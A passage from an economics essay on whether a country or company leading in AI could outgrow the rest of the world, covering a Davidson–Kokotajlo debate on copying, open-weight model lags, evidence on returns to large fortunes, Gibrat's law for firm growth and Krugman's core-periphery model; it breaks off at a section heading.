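The objection Davidson takes most seriously is that followers can copy the leader. Japan and China grew faster than the United States for decades by adopting technology that already existed. He thinks OpenAI made its reasoning model o1 much easier to reproduce just by announcing it with a graph of how performance improved with more computation. Customers who buy access to a model can train their own models on its outputs, and anyone who buys a robot can take it apart.

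A country that wanted to stop its technology from spreading abroad would have to restrain its own companies. When an American firm sells a new machine to a German one, both gain, but other German firms also learn how to build such machines. Neither the buyer nor the seller has a reason to count this against the sale. The American government would have to ban many profitable sales, which would make the country poorer for a time in exchange for a larger share later. Davidson thinks this would take a large, coordinated effort. It might come from a small group that had seized power, or from an alliance that extended today's export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries.

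He expects a lot of copying by default because most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. Even AI that can design anything needs factories and workers, so American companies would compete to sell their AI's services abroad. The AI might instruct German workers in German factories to build robots, and those robots would build the next generation of robots in Germany.

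A factory's location determines which country's output it adds to and which government can tax it, but not who owns it. Davidson asks whether American companies might eventually buy most of the world's physical capital. If they did, Germany could have a large share of world output while Germans had a small share of world wealth.

### Kokotajlo's replies

Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the AI 2027 scenario, disagreed with Davidson about copying in the discussion that followed the essay. He argued that people leak, spy and take products apart at human speed. If AI made the leader's technology advance 100 times faster, German engineers would still need months or years to understand each new product, and by then it would be obsolete. He also thought secrets would be easier to keep, because AI systems would do the research and no human employees would know enough to leak.

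Davidson answered that AI would speed up copying as well, and that a copier starts with more clues than an inventor. He agreed that spying would decline but thought it accounted for little of the spread of technology compared with sales and publications. Kokotajlo accepted that copying might be almost 100 times faster if Germany had equally good AI, but he was imagining a leader whose AI nobody else could match for months. Davidson conceded that, if AI improved as fast as in AI 2027, a six-month lead might be equivalent to having 1,000 times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast. German firms that had to rely on the follower's AI might well be too slow.

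Kokotajlo went further and claimed that even a small country could outgrow the rest of the world. It would need a head start of years, or perhaps only months, and it would also need other countries not to attack or blockade it. A country with 5 percent of world output needs a little over four doublings to match the other 95 percent if the others' output stays constant. To do this within a six-month lead, it would have to double its output about every six weeks.

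They still disagree mainly about how fast factories can multiply while the lead lasts. Davidson expects improvements in AI software to run out eventually, after which followers would catch up in AI. If industry still had years of growth ahead, the followers could then copy the leader's technology. Kokotajlo expects industry to take off during the software boom, so the leader would already own more than half of the capital useful for further growth.

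Davidson also pointed out that the leader would need the cooperation of companies such as ASML, which could wait six months and deal with the follower if the leader offered too little. Kokotajlo thought the leader could buy ASML, hack it or hire its suppliers. Davidson replied that rebuilding ASML's factories from its suppliers' output would take months that the leader could not spare.

### How far behind followers are now

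Some evidence on copying comes from *open-weight* AI models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in May 2026 that the best of them had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. Its list of findings, *Open-weight models*, gives about three months for October 2025. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine-learning researcher Raschka (2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, 93 days behind on 3 December 2026, and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

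The lag is longer on some tasks. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reports a gap of six to seven months on skills useful in hacking, and Epoch found a gap of about seven months in judging furniture assembly from photographs. Developers may also tune their models to well-known tests. *How far behind are open models* compares results on public and private tests and concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

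Even a gap of seven or eight months would be small, given how much less the followers spend. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Copying probably explains only part of how the followers keep up. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* argues that *distillation*, or training a model on the outputs of a better one, contributed little to Kimi K3, an earlier model in the same series. If so, the followers make many of the advances themselves, and secrecy would not prevent those advances.

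Attempts to hold followers back may be having some effect. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* attributes delays at Chinese developers to stricter American rules on renting out chips in Asia and better defences against distillation. It suggests a gap of three to six months could grow to nine. American AI companies are also asking Congress for an antitrust exemption so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*. That would be a step toward the coordination Davidson has in mind, although it covers AI models and not the robots and factories built with their help.

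A fixed lag leaves the follower relatively further behind when growth is faster, which supports Kokotajlo's argument. Suppose the follower's whole economy were as far behind as its AI, and both economies had reached the same maximum growth rate. If output doubled once a year, a four-month lag would leave the leader only 26 percent larger. For the leader to be 100 times as large, output would have to double every 18 days with a four-month lag, or every 41 days with a nine-month lag. But physical technology may take more or less time to copy than AI models, and nobody has measured that lag for an economy run by machines.

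### One company against everyone else

Davidson thinks a company could conceivably outgrow the rest of the world too, but it would first need a monopoly on the best AI. The first company to automate AI research might gain a temporary lead and extend it by buying most of the world's AI chips, lobbying for favourable rules or sabotaging its competitors. A company is also better coordinated than a country, so it could more easily refuse sales that would help others catch up.

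The company would then need more than half of the world's physical capital before its monopoly ended. Forethought's figure of 400 trillion dollars for the world total comes from multiplying annual output of about 100 trillion by four. Even a company that spent 1 trillion dollars a year could not buy its way past that, so it would need machines that build more machines. Davidson generously assumes that it starts with 1 trillion dollars of such capital and keeps its monopoly for another nine months. If the capital doubles every month, it reaches

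1 trillion × 2^9 = 512 trillion dollars.

That is 56 percent of the total if everyone else's capital stays at 400 trillion. The table shows how quickly different actors' capital would have to double to match everyone else's combined capital before their lead ran out. It assumes that the others don't grow and that an actor's share of capital equals its share of output.

| Actor | Doublings needed | Lead of 93 days | Lead of six months | Lead of nine months |
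|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country with 25% of the world's capital | 1.6 | 59 days | 115 days | 173 days |
| Country with 5% | 4.2 | 22 days | 43 days | 64 days |
| Company with 1 trillion dollars | 8.6 | 11 days | 21 days | 32 days |

Davidson originally thought the company would probably fail, because he expected physical capital to double only about once a year soon after AGI. At that rate, the company would need a monopoly lasting more than eight years. Governments would also have strong reasons to intervene, since industrial power on that scale could become military power.

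In the discussion, he explained that he had used the growth rate soon after AGI because manufacturers learn by producing. If the rest of the world got AGI while it still had more physical capital, it would produce more, learn more and soon have better machines as well. This argument assumes that more intelligent AI can't learn much more from each machine it builds.

Davidson later added a note to the essay saying that the relevant AI is the kind that exists after a rapid series of software improvements, not the first AGI. By then, the company would have much more capable AI and would have had longer to experiment with robots. He now considers the scenario more plausible.

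Accelerating growth would also make the task easier. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that if the growth rate of capital doubled with every three doublings of capital, capital could start with a doubling time of 2.4 months and still complete nine doublings in nine months. This corresponds to an ε of one third, and the formula for hyperbolic growth gives the same result.

In the same discussion, Davidson suggested that the most plausible version involved a six-month lead, about $250 billion of physical capital and a doubling time that starts at about a month and keeps getting shorter. He said he would still bet against it. If the doubling time stayed at one month, the company would end up with $16 trillion, or 4 percent of the $400 trillion that everyone else has. To match everyone else within six months, it would have to double its capital about every 17 days on average.

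## Whether larger fortunes earn higher returns

Nobody can measure the own-size exponent ε of the economies in Davidson's scenarios, because those economies don't exist yet. But a few countries record personal wealth well enough to show whether larger fortunes earn higher rates of return.

Norway taxes wealth as well as income, so its authorities record what each resident owns. *Heterogeneity and Persistence in Returns to Wealth* (Fagereng, Guiso and colleagues, 2020) uses these records to calculate real returns for about three million adults a year from 2005 to 2015. It adds up each person's income from assets, including capital gains and the rental value of a home, subtracts interest on debt, and divides the result by the value of the assets. The average return was 3.8 percent a year when every krone counted equally, but almost zero when every person counted equally, because people with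 more wealth earned higher returns. People at the 90th percentile of net worth earned 18 percentage points more than people at the 10th, or 10 points more after tax.

Much of that gap comes from debt. The poorest fifth owe more than they own, and interest payments make their returns negative. Among people with positive net worth, returns still rise with wealth, and they rise faster above roughly the 80th percentile, where private businesses start to replace houses in portfolios. Businesses make up 2 percent of assets for people between the median and the 90th percentile and 85 percent for the richest 0.01 percent. Businesses earned 10.4 percent a year, compared with 4.9 percent for housing and 0.8 percent for safe financial assets.

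Bach, Calvet and Sodini (2020), in *Rich Pickings?*, reconstructed the balance sheet of every Swedish household from 2000 to 2007. Eight years of returns are too noisy to give a reliable long-run average, so they estimated how strongly each asset moves with share and property prices, then used more than 30 years of market data to calculate each portfolio's expected return. The table gives returns on net wealth above the rate on Treasury bills (short-term government debt), which was about 1.5 percentage points above inflation.

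| Position in the wealth distribution | Expected return | Standard deviation | Expected compound return | Actual return, 2001–2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40th to 50th percentile | 4.5% | 13.0% | 3.1% | 2.6% |
| 80th to 90th | 5.0% | 10.9% | 4.1% | 4.0% |
| 99th to 99.5th | 6.6% | 16.6% | 4.7% | 3.7% |
| 99.9th to 99.99th | 8.2% | 27.6% | 4.0% | 3.6% |
| Richest 0.01% | 8.3% | 32.8% | 3.0% | 2.5% |

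The expected return barely changes between the 30th and 90th percentiles of wealth and then rises steeply. The compound return, which a typical fortune earns over many years, peaks in the lower half of the top 1 percent. Large swings reduce the compound return. For example, a fortune that gains 50 percent and then loses 50 percent has an average return of zero but ends up 25 percent smaller. Over 30 years, the average fortune in the richest 0.01 percent would grow about 16-fold in real terms at the expected return, but the typical one would grow only fourfold at the compound return, because a few very large successes raise the average.

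### Risk, fees, skill and luck

Bach and colleagues attribute most of the higher expected return to risk. Private firms, commercial property, shares and other risky financial assets make up around 10 percent of assets for the poorer 70 percent of households and 95 percent for the richest 0.01 percent. To test for skill, they compared each group's actual return with that of a passive portfolio exposed to the same risks. On total assets, the two returns differed by at most 0.3 percentage points a year in every wealth group.

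They applied the same test to American charitable foundations, which resemble the university endowments that Piketty studied. Over 28 years, foundations worth more than 5 billion dollars earned 4.3 percent a year above the riskless rate, while those worth less than 1 million dollars earned 3.0 percent. The large foundations' exposure to the stock market was also higher, by almost exactly the same proportion as their returns. This counts against Piketty's explanation that large endowments earn more because they hire better managers, although the test did not include university endowments.

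Wealthier people do get better interest rates on some deposits and loans. Norwegian banks pay higher interest on larger deposits. In Sweden, the second-poorest tenth of households pay 7 percentage points more than the Treasury bill rate on their debts, while the richest 0.01 percent pay 1 point more, because their loans are larger and their credit risk is lower. These better rates matter little to someone with few debts and little cash.

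Fagereng and colleagues give skill and knowledge a larger role. They found persistent differences in returns even on insured bank deposits, which risk cannot explain. Part of their disagreement with the Swedish study is about measurement. They calculated returns on private firms from accounting profits and the value that owners report for tax. If owners understate that value, returns look too high, especially among the rich. When Fagereng and colleagues valued the firms with stock-market multiples instead, returns changed little for most people but fell at the very top. The Swedish data cover too few years to rule out a small advantage in skill. The financial portfolios of the richest 0.01 percent beat their benchmark by half a percentage point a year, which could be due to chance.

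Fagereng and colleagues ranked people by their financial wealth in 2004 and averaged their returns over the next eleven years, to keep luck from creating a false link between wealth and returns. Average returns rose with initial rank, even after an adjustment for volatility.

Whether a poorer saver can displace a rich consumer depends partly on whether larger fortunes earn higher returns because they take more risk or because they can buy something smaller fortunes cannot. If the cause is risk, the saver can match the consumer's expected return by choosing the same kind of portfolio, often through a fund, and the consumer's larger fortune gives no lasting protection against displacement.

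### The person or the fortune

High returns among the rich could come from *scale dependence*, in which being rich raises a person's returns, or from *type dependence*, in which people who earn high returns for other reasons become rich. To separate them, Fagereng and colleagues estimated

return = θ × wealth percentile + personal effect + year effect + error.

The personal effect absorbs everything about a person that stays the same, so θ measures how that person's return changes when their wealth rank changes. Moving up one percentile is estimated to raise the return by 0.14 percentage points before tax and 0.09 to 0.10 after tax. Fixed differences between people, or type, also matter. In a fuller model, adding personal effects raised the explained share of the variation in returns from 33 to 50 percent. According to an earlier version by Fagereng and colleagues, type accounts for most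 of the link between wealth and returns below the 95th percentile, while type and compensation for risk both contribute above it.

Bach and colleagues compared twins, who have similar backgrounds but often very different wealth. When one twin is in the richest 0.5 percent, the other is outside it 84 percent of the time. Across all twins, those in the richest 0.01 percent had an expected return 3.3 percentage points above that of the median tenth. Within twin pairs, the gap was 3.6 points. It should have been smaller within pairs if shared genes and upbringing explained the high returns of the rich. Twins also tended to have similar expected returns, which is evidence for type dependence.

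The twin test assumes that differences in wealth within a pair are unrelated to anything else that affects returns. A twin who founds a successful company can violate this assumption, because the company both makes that twin rich and fills the portfolio with a risky asset with a high expected return. Bach and colleagues report several checks that support the assumption. But about 36,000 pairs a year should include only about seven households from the richest 0.01 percent, so the estimate for that group rests on very few people.

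A return advantage that comes from the owner's talent or appetite for risk mostly disappears when the owner dies. In Norway, a parent's persistent advantage of 5 points predicts an advantage of only about 0.6 points for the child. An advantage that comes from the size of the fortune passes to an heir who inherits all of it.

### Why top shares rose so fast

The speed of past changes in inequality gives indirect evidence on whether larger fortunes earn higher returns. Fagereng and colleagues describe a model by Benhabib, Bisin and Zhu in which people keep the same rate of return for life and partly pass it on to their children, and wealth has no effect on returns. The model can reproduce a highly unequal distribution of wealth, but Gabaix, Lasry, Lions and Moll (2016) showed that it cannot reproduce how quickly top shares have risen in the United States. They also showed that adding scale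 dependence is one way to match that speed.

Someone whose wealth grows 3 percentage points a year faster than average needs 154 years to go from average wealth to 100 times the average. With a lead of 15 points a year, the same climb takes 31 years. For top shares to change within a few decades, either some people's wealth must grow at something closer to the faster rate, or fortunes already at the top must speed up. The speed of the rise in top shares therefore supports some combination of extreme types and scale effects, but doesn't show how much each contributes.

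*A Statistical Model of Inequality* (Fernholz, 2018) lets the growth rate of wealth differ by rank for any reason, so it does not depend on a particular explanation. In one set of American data, top wealth shares have risen so quickly since the mid-1980s that the model may have no stable distribution that fits them. In that case, a tiny minority would eventually hold all the wealth, though Fernholz considers the trend unlikely to continue. Some studies based on household surveys find smaller increases in top shares or none.

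Swedish data show that top wealth shares can rise without higher average returns at the top. Bach and colleagues gave each household its actual return and assumed that all households added the same percentage to their wealth from other income. This closely reproduced the yearly changes in the top shares, with a correlation of 0.95 for the richest 0.01 percent. That group's share rose by about a quarter of a percentage point a year, although its average return was no higher than that of the median tenth. The wide spread of returns probably caused the rise, because chance can concentrate wealth even when ε is zero.

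In an earlier simulation, which the same three economists describe on VoxEU, wealth also concentrated rapidly. If households reinvested their returns, the share of the richest 0.01 percent would grow by 4.5 percent a year. The economists attribute this to both the higher average return on risky assets and the few fortunes that grow enormously by chance.

### Estimates of the exponent

If a fortune of size W1 earns r1 and one of size W2 earns r2, and both reinvest the same fraction, then

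ε = ln(r2/r1) / ln(W2/W1).

If the return rises from 4 to 6 percent over a hundredfold difference in wealth, for example, the return is proportional to wealth raised to the power 0.09. Such an exponent can't be calculated for the Norwegian gap between the 10th and 90th percentiles, because people at the 10th have negative wealth.

The Swedish figures allow an estimate. The richest 0.01 percent own 5.6 percent of all net wealth, so their average fortune is 560 times the national mean. The bottom 99 percent own 79 percent, so their average is 0.8 times the mean. A household with that average wealth is probably between the 60th and 80th percentiles, where the expected real return is 6.3 percent. The exponents below are calculated from published returns and wealth shares.

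| Comparison | Returns | Size ratio | ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden, average of the poorer 99% and richest 0.01%, expected return | 6.3% and 9.8% | 700 | 0.07 |
| The same, after personal taxes | 5.9% and 8.9% | 700 | 0.06 |
| The same, compound return | 5.3% and 4.5% | 700 | −0.03 |
| Sweden, rest of the top 1% and richest 0.01%, expected return | 8.5% and 9.8% | 36 | 0.04 |
| American foundations, return above the riskless rate | 3.0% and 4.3% | over 5,000 | below 0.05 |

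The expected return is the right measure for the combined wealth of a large group, because the average includes the rare fortunes that multiply many times. For one owner with a few concentrated bets, the compound return is a better guide, and by that measure the richest Swedes have no advantage. Even an exponent of 0.07 is weak, since a leader that starts 10 percent ahead would have to double more than 80 times to become 100 times as large as the follower.

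### Taxes, spending and heirs

Returns increase an owner's wealth only if they are not taxed away or spent. Swedish households in the richest 0.01 percent pay 0.9 percent of their net wealth a year in personal capital taxes, while those between the 60th and 80th percentiles pay about 0.5 percent. After these taxes, the richest households' return is still 3 percentage points higher. Their wealth would nevertheless grow no faster if they spent 3 percent of it each year while the other households lived on their wages and reinvested all their returns.

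Saving from wages can even make larger fortunes grow at a lower rate than smaller ones. Saving 10,000 dollars of wages adds 4 percentage points to the growth rate of a household's wealth if its net worth is 250,000 dollars, but only 0.01 points if its net worth is 100 million dollars.

Small differences in how fast the largest fortunes grow can have large effects over time. Fernholz estimates that an annual tax of 1 to 2 percent on the wealth of the richest 1 percent of households would return American inequality to roughly its 1970s level. He assumes that the 2012 wealth distribution was stable and that a 1 percent tax slows a fortune's growth by one percentage point.

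Dividing a fortune between two heirs every 30 years lowers the growth of each holding by 2.3 percentage points a year, and dividing it among three lowers it by 3.7. This reduces the ratio between two families' holdings only if the richer family has more heirs or gives more away. Heirs can offset a two-way split by marrying people as rich as themselves. A foundation that never divides its wealth gains on families that do. In Sweden, consumption, wages, gifts and turnover among the rich together had little net effect on top shares between 2000 and 2007, but those seven years are only about a quarter of a generation.

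### Whether returns keep rising

An exponent calculated from two points doesn't determine the shape of the curve between or beyond them. Suppose someone in the richest 0.01 percent reinvests their whole expected return of 9.8 percent, compounded continuously. If the return stays constant, the fortune grows 134-fold in 50 years. If the return follows a power law with the Swedish exponent, the fortune grows about 380-fold in 50 years and reaches infinity after about 150 years. If the return rises in a straight line with the logarithm of wealth, by 0.37 points per doubling, the fortune grows about 270-fold in 50 years. Its growth keeps accelerating, but it remains finite at all times, as in Ord's x × log x equation.

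The Norwegian equation implies yet another shape, in which returns rise linearly with wealth percentile. Within the top 1 percent, returns can therefore differ by at most 0.14 points, even though the richest 0.01 percent of Norwegians have about 29 times the assets of those between the 99th and 99.9th percentiles. A rule based on percentile may describe most of the population, but it cannot describe how large fortunes grow relative to one another.

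None of these shapes fits the Swedish brackets well. The expected return is almost flat across the middle brackets, rises through the top tenth and then levels off, gaining 0.15 points between the two richest brackets. If those two differ in wealth as much as they do in Norway, where the richer one has about six times the assets, ε between them is only about 0.01.

We would expect this levelling off if risk explains the higher returns. An owner who already holds 95 percent of their assets in risky investments can't raise that share much without borrowing. For the richest 0.01 percent, the expected return on private firms is 9.1 percentage points above the Treasury bill rate, and it is no lower for poorer owners. So even a fortune held entirely in private firms would earn less than a percentage point more than the richest group already does. Growth would then approach an ordinary exponential.

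There is little evidence about the very largest fortunes. The richest 0.01 percent consists of 476 households in Sweden and about 300 people in Norway, and neither study reports separate returns for the largest fortunes within that group. Most of the group's wealth is in private firms that have no market price. Bach and colleagues estimate the value and risk of these firms from listed companies, so an error in those estimates would change the expected return more for this group than for any other. The data also omit wealth hidden abroad.

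Even these fortunes are small relative to the economy. The average household in Sweden's richest 0.01 percent owns about 0.012 percent of the country's net wealth, which is too little to recapture much of the benefit that research it funds gives others, or to control a technology that everyone else needs. The low exponents therefore apply to rich investors in a market shared with many others, and don't rule out a higher exponent for an owner with a tenth of the economy.

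## Whether large firms grow faster than small ones

The largest Scandinavian fortunes consist mostly of private firms, and economists have studied the growth of firms for much longer than the returns on fortunes. In 1931 the French economist Robert Gibrat proposed that a firm's expected growth rate does not depend on its size, a claim known as *Gibrat's law*.

Gibrat's model also assumes that a firm's growth in one year is unrelated to its growth in the next, and that firms don't affect one another (Amaral, Buldyrev and colleagues, 1997, *Scaling Behavior in Economics*). Firms that start at the same size then differ in size more and more over time, as fortunes do when only luck separates them.

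The usual test of the law is a regression of next year's size on this year's:

ln S(t+1) = a + b × ln S(t) + u,

where S is a firm's sales, assets or number of employees, a and b are constants, and u is a random shock. If the slope b is 1, size has no effect on growth. If b is above 1, large firms grow faster, and if it is below 1, they grow more slowly.

Apart from random shocks, the logarithm of the size ratio between two firms is multiplied by b every year. If b is 1.01, this logarithm doubles in 70 years, and a leader that starts 10 percent ahead takes about 390 years to become 100 times as large as the follower. If b is 0.99, the logarithm halves in 69 years and the two firms converge in size.

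Dividing b − 1 by a firm's growth rate gives ε at that firm's size. For a firm that grows 5 percent a year, an ε of 0.1 corresponds to a b of only 1.005, so a slope very close to 1 can still mean a noticeable effect of size. Unlike the power law, the regression with b above 1 implies that growth accelerates as in Ord's x × log x equation, without size reaching infinity in finite time.

### Closures and temporary shocks

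Firms that fail leave the sample, which can make small firms seem to grow faster than they do. Suppose that half of all firms, large and small, gain 20 percent in sales in a given year and the other half lose 20 percent. The large firms all survive, but half of the small firms that lose sales go out of business. The surviving small firms have grown by 6.7 percent on average, while the large firms have averaged no growth. Yet small firms as a group have lost 20 percent of their sales, because a quarter of them have closed.

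Counting closures can reverse the result. Amaral and colleagues describe research by Dunne and co-authors that compared single-plant and multi-plant businesses. Average growth fell with size among single-plant businesses. Among multi-plant businesses, larger survivors also grew more slowly, but larger businesses failed so much less often that average growth rose modestly with size when failures were included.

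Temporary shocks can also make small firms seem to grow faster than large ones. Suppose two firms normally have 100 employees each. One year the first has 90 and the second has 110, and the next year both return to 100. The firm that looked small has grown by 11 percent and the one that looked large has shrunk by 9 percent, although size had no effect on either. Mistakes in the records produce the same pattern.

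Ranking firms by their size at the start of the period avoids mistaking past luck for an effect of size, but it doesn't solve this problem. Researchers can instead rank firms by their average size over the two years. The firm that dropped to 90 then counts as equally small in the year it shrank and in the year it recovered, so the changes cancel out.

### Size and age

By the 1960s, economists had tested Gibrat's law several times. The results were mixed, but none of the tests convincingly rejected it, according to *Size and Growth of Japanese Plants*. In 1987, David Evans and Bronwyn Hall tested the law again, correcting for firms that had closed.

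Evans (1987), in *Tests of Alternative Theories of Firm Growth*, studied a sample of American manufacturers from 1976 to 1982. Firm growth fell with size and age, and this result held under different assumptions about closures and the shape of the relationship. In *The Relationship between Firm Growth, Size, and Age* (1987), Evans used all the firms in 100 manufacturing industries. Growth again fell with size, but less steeply among larger firms.

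*The Relationship between Firm Size and Firm Growth* (Hall, 1987) covers only manufacturers listed on the stock market. The evidence against Gibrat's law was weak for the smaller firms, and the law held for the larger ones. Correcting for firms that left the sample did not change this. Hall also found that most changes in a firm's employment were permanent and that the records contained almost no error, so temporary shocks probably did not create the result.

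The choice of measure may matter too. Singh and Whittington, in earlier work cited by Amaral and colleagues, measured size by assets and found that growth rose slightly with size. Amaral and colleagues tried several measures on listed American manufacturers from 1974 to 1993 and found no significant relationship between size and average growth. Their estimates of b − 1 for individual years were smaller than 0.01 in magnitude and varied in sign. For firms that grow 5 percent a year, this is consistent with any ε between −0.2 and 0.2.

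The best evidence on age comes from Census Bureau records that extend well beyond manufacturing. *Who Creates Jobs?* (Haltiwanger, Jarmin and Miranda, 2013) found no systematic relationship between firm size and employment growth after controlling for firm age.

A firm's age can make its size appear to affect growth, because most young firms are small. Suppose young firms grow 10 percent a year and old firms 2 percent, whatever their size. If half of small firms are young but only a tenth of large ones are, small firms grow 6 percent on average and large firms 2.8 percent. In a regression that omits age, this difference would look like an effect of size.

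Evans connects the effect of age to the economist Boyan Jovanovic's theory that firms learn how efficient they are only by operating. A new firm that turns out to be efficient expands quickly, while an inefficient one shrinks or closes. Older firms have less to learn, so their growth is slower and steadier. In this theory, a young firm's rapid growth does not reliably predict how fast it will grow later, even if being large does not slow it down.

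### Steadier growth in larger firms

Size has a much clearer effect on how much growth rates vary. Amaral and colleagues found that the standard deviation of annual growth is proportional to size raised to the power −0.2 for sales, and −0.18 for employees and assets. The relationship for sales holds across eight orders of magnitude.

A firm with 1,000 times the sales of another has growth rates about a quarter as variable. If the larger firm were a collection of 1,000 independent small ones, its growth rates would be about 1/32 as variable. The much smaller reduction suggests that the parts of a large firm tend to do well or badly together.

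Steadier growth makes a large drop in sales much less likely. Growth rates roughly follow a tent-shaped distribution, which produces extreme values more often than a normal distribution does. Suppose average growth is zero and the standard deviation is 40 percent for a small firm and 10 percent for a large one. The small firm then has a 1 in 23 chance of losing at least half its sales in a year, while the large firm has a chance of about 1 in 36,000.

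But large firms can also disappear through mergers. Among the listed manufacturers, firms of every size were almost equally likely to leave the database through a merger, a change of name or a bankruptcy.

The difference in variability also affects total growth. Amaral and colleagues average the logarithms of growth, which corresponds to the compound return on a fortune. If each group kept its standard deviation but had an average logarithm of zero, the total sales of the small firms would grow by 8.7 percent a year and those of the large firms by 0.5 percent, because a few small firms would grow much faster than the rest.

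### A century of rising concentration

Corporate concentration in the United States has risen over the past century, which is surprising if size has so little effect on average growth. In *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration*, Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann (2024) used tax statistics to track the size distribution of corporations from 1918 to 2018. The largest 1 percent of corporations held 70 percent of all corporate assets in 1931 and 97 percent in 2018. Their share of sales rose from 60 percent in 1959 to 80 percent in 2018.

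The timing differed between industries. The table gives the average share of assets held by the largest 1 percent of corporations in each sector.

| Sector | 1930s | 1970s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|---|
| All corporations | 72% | 85% | 97% |
| Manufacturing | 67% | 85% | 95% |
| Mining | 54% | 78% | 93% |
| Services | 46% | 57% | 87% |
| Retail and wholesale trade | 49% | 54% | 86% |
| Agriculture | 33% | 31% | 47% |

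The number of corporations rose from 463,000 in 1930 to 5.8 million in 2010, so the top 1 percent grew from about 4,600 firms to 58,000. Concentration still rose if we hold the number of firms roughly constant. The top 1 percent held 70 percent of assets in 1930, while the top 0.1 percent, about 5,800 firms, held 88 percent in 2010.

This comparison gives a rough estimate of ε if size explained the whole increase. If total corporate assets grew 3 percent a year, the group at the top grew 3.3 percent and everyone else 1.9 percent. The average firm at the top was on the order of 1,000 times as large as the average firm outside it, so ε would be about 0.07. The calculation treats each group as a fixed set of firms. In reality, fast-growing firms replace others at the top, which makes the estimate too high, while new firms add to the assets of the rest, which makes it too low.

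### What else could have concentrated assets

Alternatively, productive firms may win customers from less productive ones. Autor and co-authors call the winners *superstar firms*. Their 2020 work on census data showed rising concentration within American industries since the 1980s. This mechanism resembles type dependence in personal wealth, because a firm becomes large by growing efficiently enough to outpace others. Once it reaches the size that suits its efficiency, it no longer grows faster than other firms.

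Sornette, Wheatley and Cauwels (2019), in *The fair reward problem*, note that Google launched in 1997, after several other search engines, and became the most popular in less than three years. If a search engine's growth had depended mainly on its size, a latecomer could not have overtaken the others.

New technology can also favour large firms for a time. In a 2021 draft, Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann found that concentration rose most in the industries and periods with heavy investment in research and information technology. In another draft, they reported that output grew faster in industries where concentration rose more. The cost of developing software, like a fixed fee for investment advice, is proportionally smaller for larger firms, so they gain share when such software first becomes useful. The advantage levels off once the cost is a negligible part of their revenue.

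Mergers raise concentration even if no business grows. Philip Morris became a major seller of food and beer by acquiring General Foods and Miller Beer, which increased its own size but not the combined size of all firms. Splits lower concentration, as when AT&T separated from its manufacturing and computer divisions. In the tax data, a parent company and the subsidiaries in its consolidated tax return count as one firm.

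Fewer new firms would also raise concentration, since young firms would take less business from old ones. Some economists attribute part of the recent increase in concentration to demographic change, which can reduce the number of start-ups. But a lack of new firms is unlikely to explain the increase over the whole century, given how much the number of corporations grew. Chance alone can also concentrate assets, even among firms with the same expected growth rate.

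Profit margins give some evidence against a lasting advantage of size. Kwon and colleagues found no long-run trend in net income per dollar of sales. If large firms had always earned higher margins, the average margin should have risen as their share of the economy grew. Large firms may have lower costs but pass the savings on to customers, which would leave their owners no extra profit per dollar of sales to reinvest.

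Amaral and colleagues found that the size distribution of listed manufacturers stayed almost the same from 1974 to 1993, whereas Gibrat's model predicts that random growth would steadily widen it. A positive ε would have widened it even faster, unless firms entering and leaving offset the effect.

The distribution of firm sizes is harder to interpret, because a good fit to a power law does not rule out a positive ε. *Continuum rich-get-richer processes* (Dewhurst, Danforth and Dodds, 2018) shows that growth proportional to size, combined with a steady arrival of new firms, leads to a power law, which fits American firms from 1977 to 2013. But in the paper's formula for growth that rises faster than size, the size distribution of the largest firms also approaches a power law.

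### The range for firms and what holds it down

The evidence from firms is consistent with an ε between about −0.2 and 0.2. The comparison by age suggests a value near zero, and the concentration figures make it hard to exclude 0.1. Even at 0.2, a leader that starts 10 percent ahead would need more than 31 doublings to become 100 times as large as the follower. This range applies only to growth; returns on investment could still rise with size if large firms reinvest less of their profits.

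The advantage seems to weaken for the very largest firms. Kwon and colleagues note that studies of only the 20 or so largest American firms tend to find smaller increases in those firms' share. They also cite the economist Lawrence White's observation that being relatively large seems to help, but the advantages of giant size may be overblown.

Management is one likely limit on a firm's growth. Amaral and colleagues point out that a firm needs time to build an organisation that can support production on a modern scale. They also cite the economist Robert Lucas's suggestion that differences in managerial ability determine how large firms become. If good managers are scarce, a firm can't double in size just by doubling its machines. Software that could manage as well as people would weaken this limit, because a firm could copy it.

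The size of a firm's market also limits its growth. A firm that already has 60 percent of a market cannot double its sales there unless the market grows, so it must enter other markets, where it may have no advantage. Kwon and colleagues cite research suggesting that as large firms expand into more markets, concentration can fall in the market for a particular product or place even while it rises in the whole economy.

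Antitrust law can limit growth by blocking mergers or breaking up a dominant firm. Some economists attribute part of the recent rise in concentration to changes in antitrust policy and regulation. Unlike a shortage of managers or customers, this limit depends on political decisions, which a large enough firm may be able to influence.

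## Concentration of industry in one region

Having other firms nearby may help a firm grow, even if its own size doesn't. A region with a slight lead could then attract its neighbours' industry until they have none left. Krugman's *Increasing Returns and Economic Geography* (1991) showed how this can happen to two regions that start out identical. Economists call his theory the *core-periphery model*, after the industrial core and agricultural periphery it can produce.

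### Two identical regions

In the model, each region has the same number of farmers, who can't leave, while factory workers move to whichever region offers higher real wages. Everyone spends a fraction μ of their income on manufactured goods and the rest on food.

Each factory makes its own brand. It needs a fixed number of workers before it can produce anything, so its average cost falls as output rises, and making each brand in only one place is more profitable. The *elasticity of substitution*, σ, measures how readily buyers switch between brands. If σ is 5, a factory that raises its price by 1 percent sells about 5 percent fewer units. Shipping food between regions is free, but part of every shipment of manufactured goods is lost on the way. The *shipping factor*, T, is the number of units a factory must send for one to arrive.

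New factories open until profits fall to zero, which makes output per factory the same in both regions. A region therefore gains industry by adding factories rather than enlarging them.

Two forces pull industry together. Factories save on shipping if they are close to many buyers, and the workers they attract are buyers too. Workers also want to be close to many suppliers, because locally made goods carry no shipping cost, so the same wage buys more. Competition to sell to farmers spreads industry out, because a factory in a region with few others can sell to the local farmers more cheaply than distant competitors can.

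### When concentration can last

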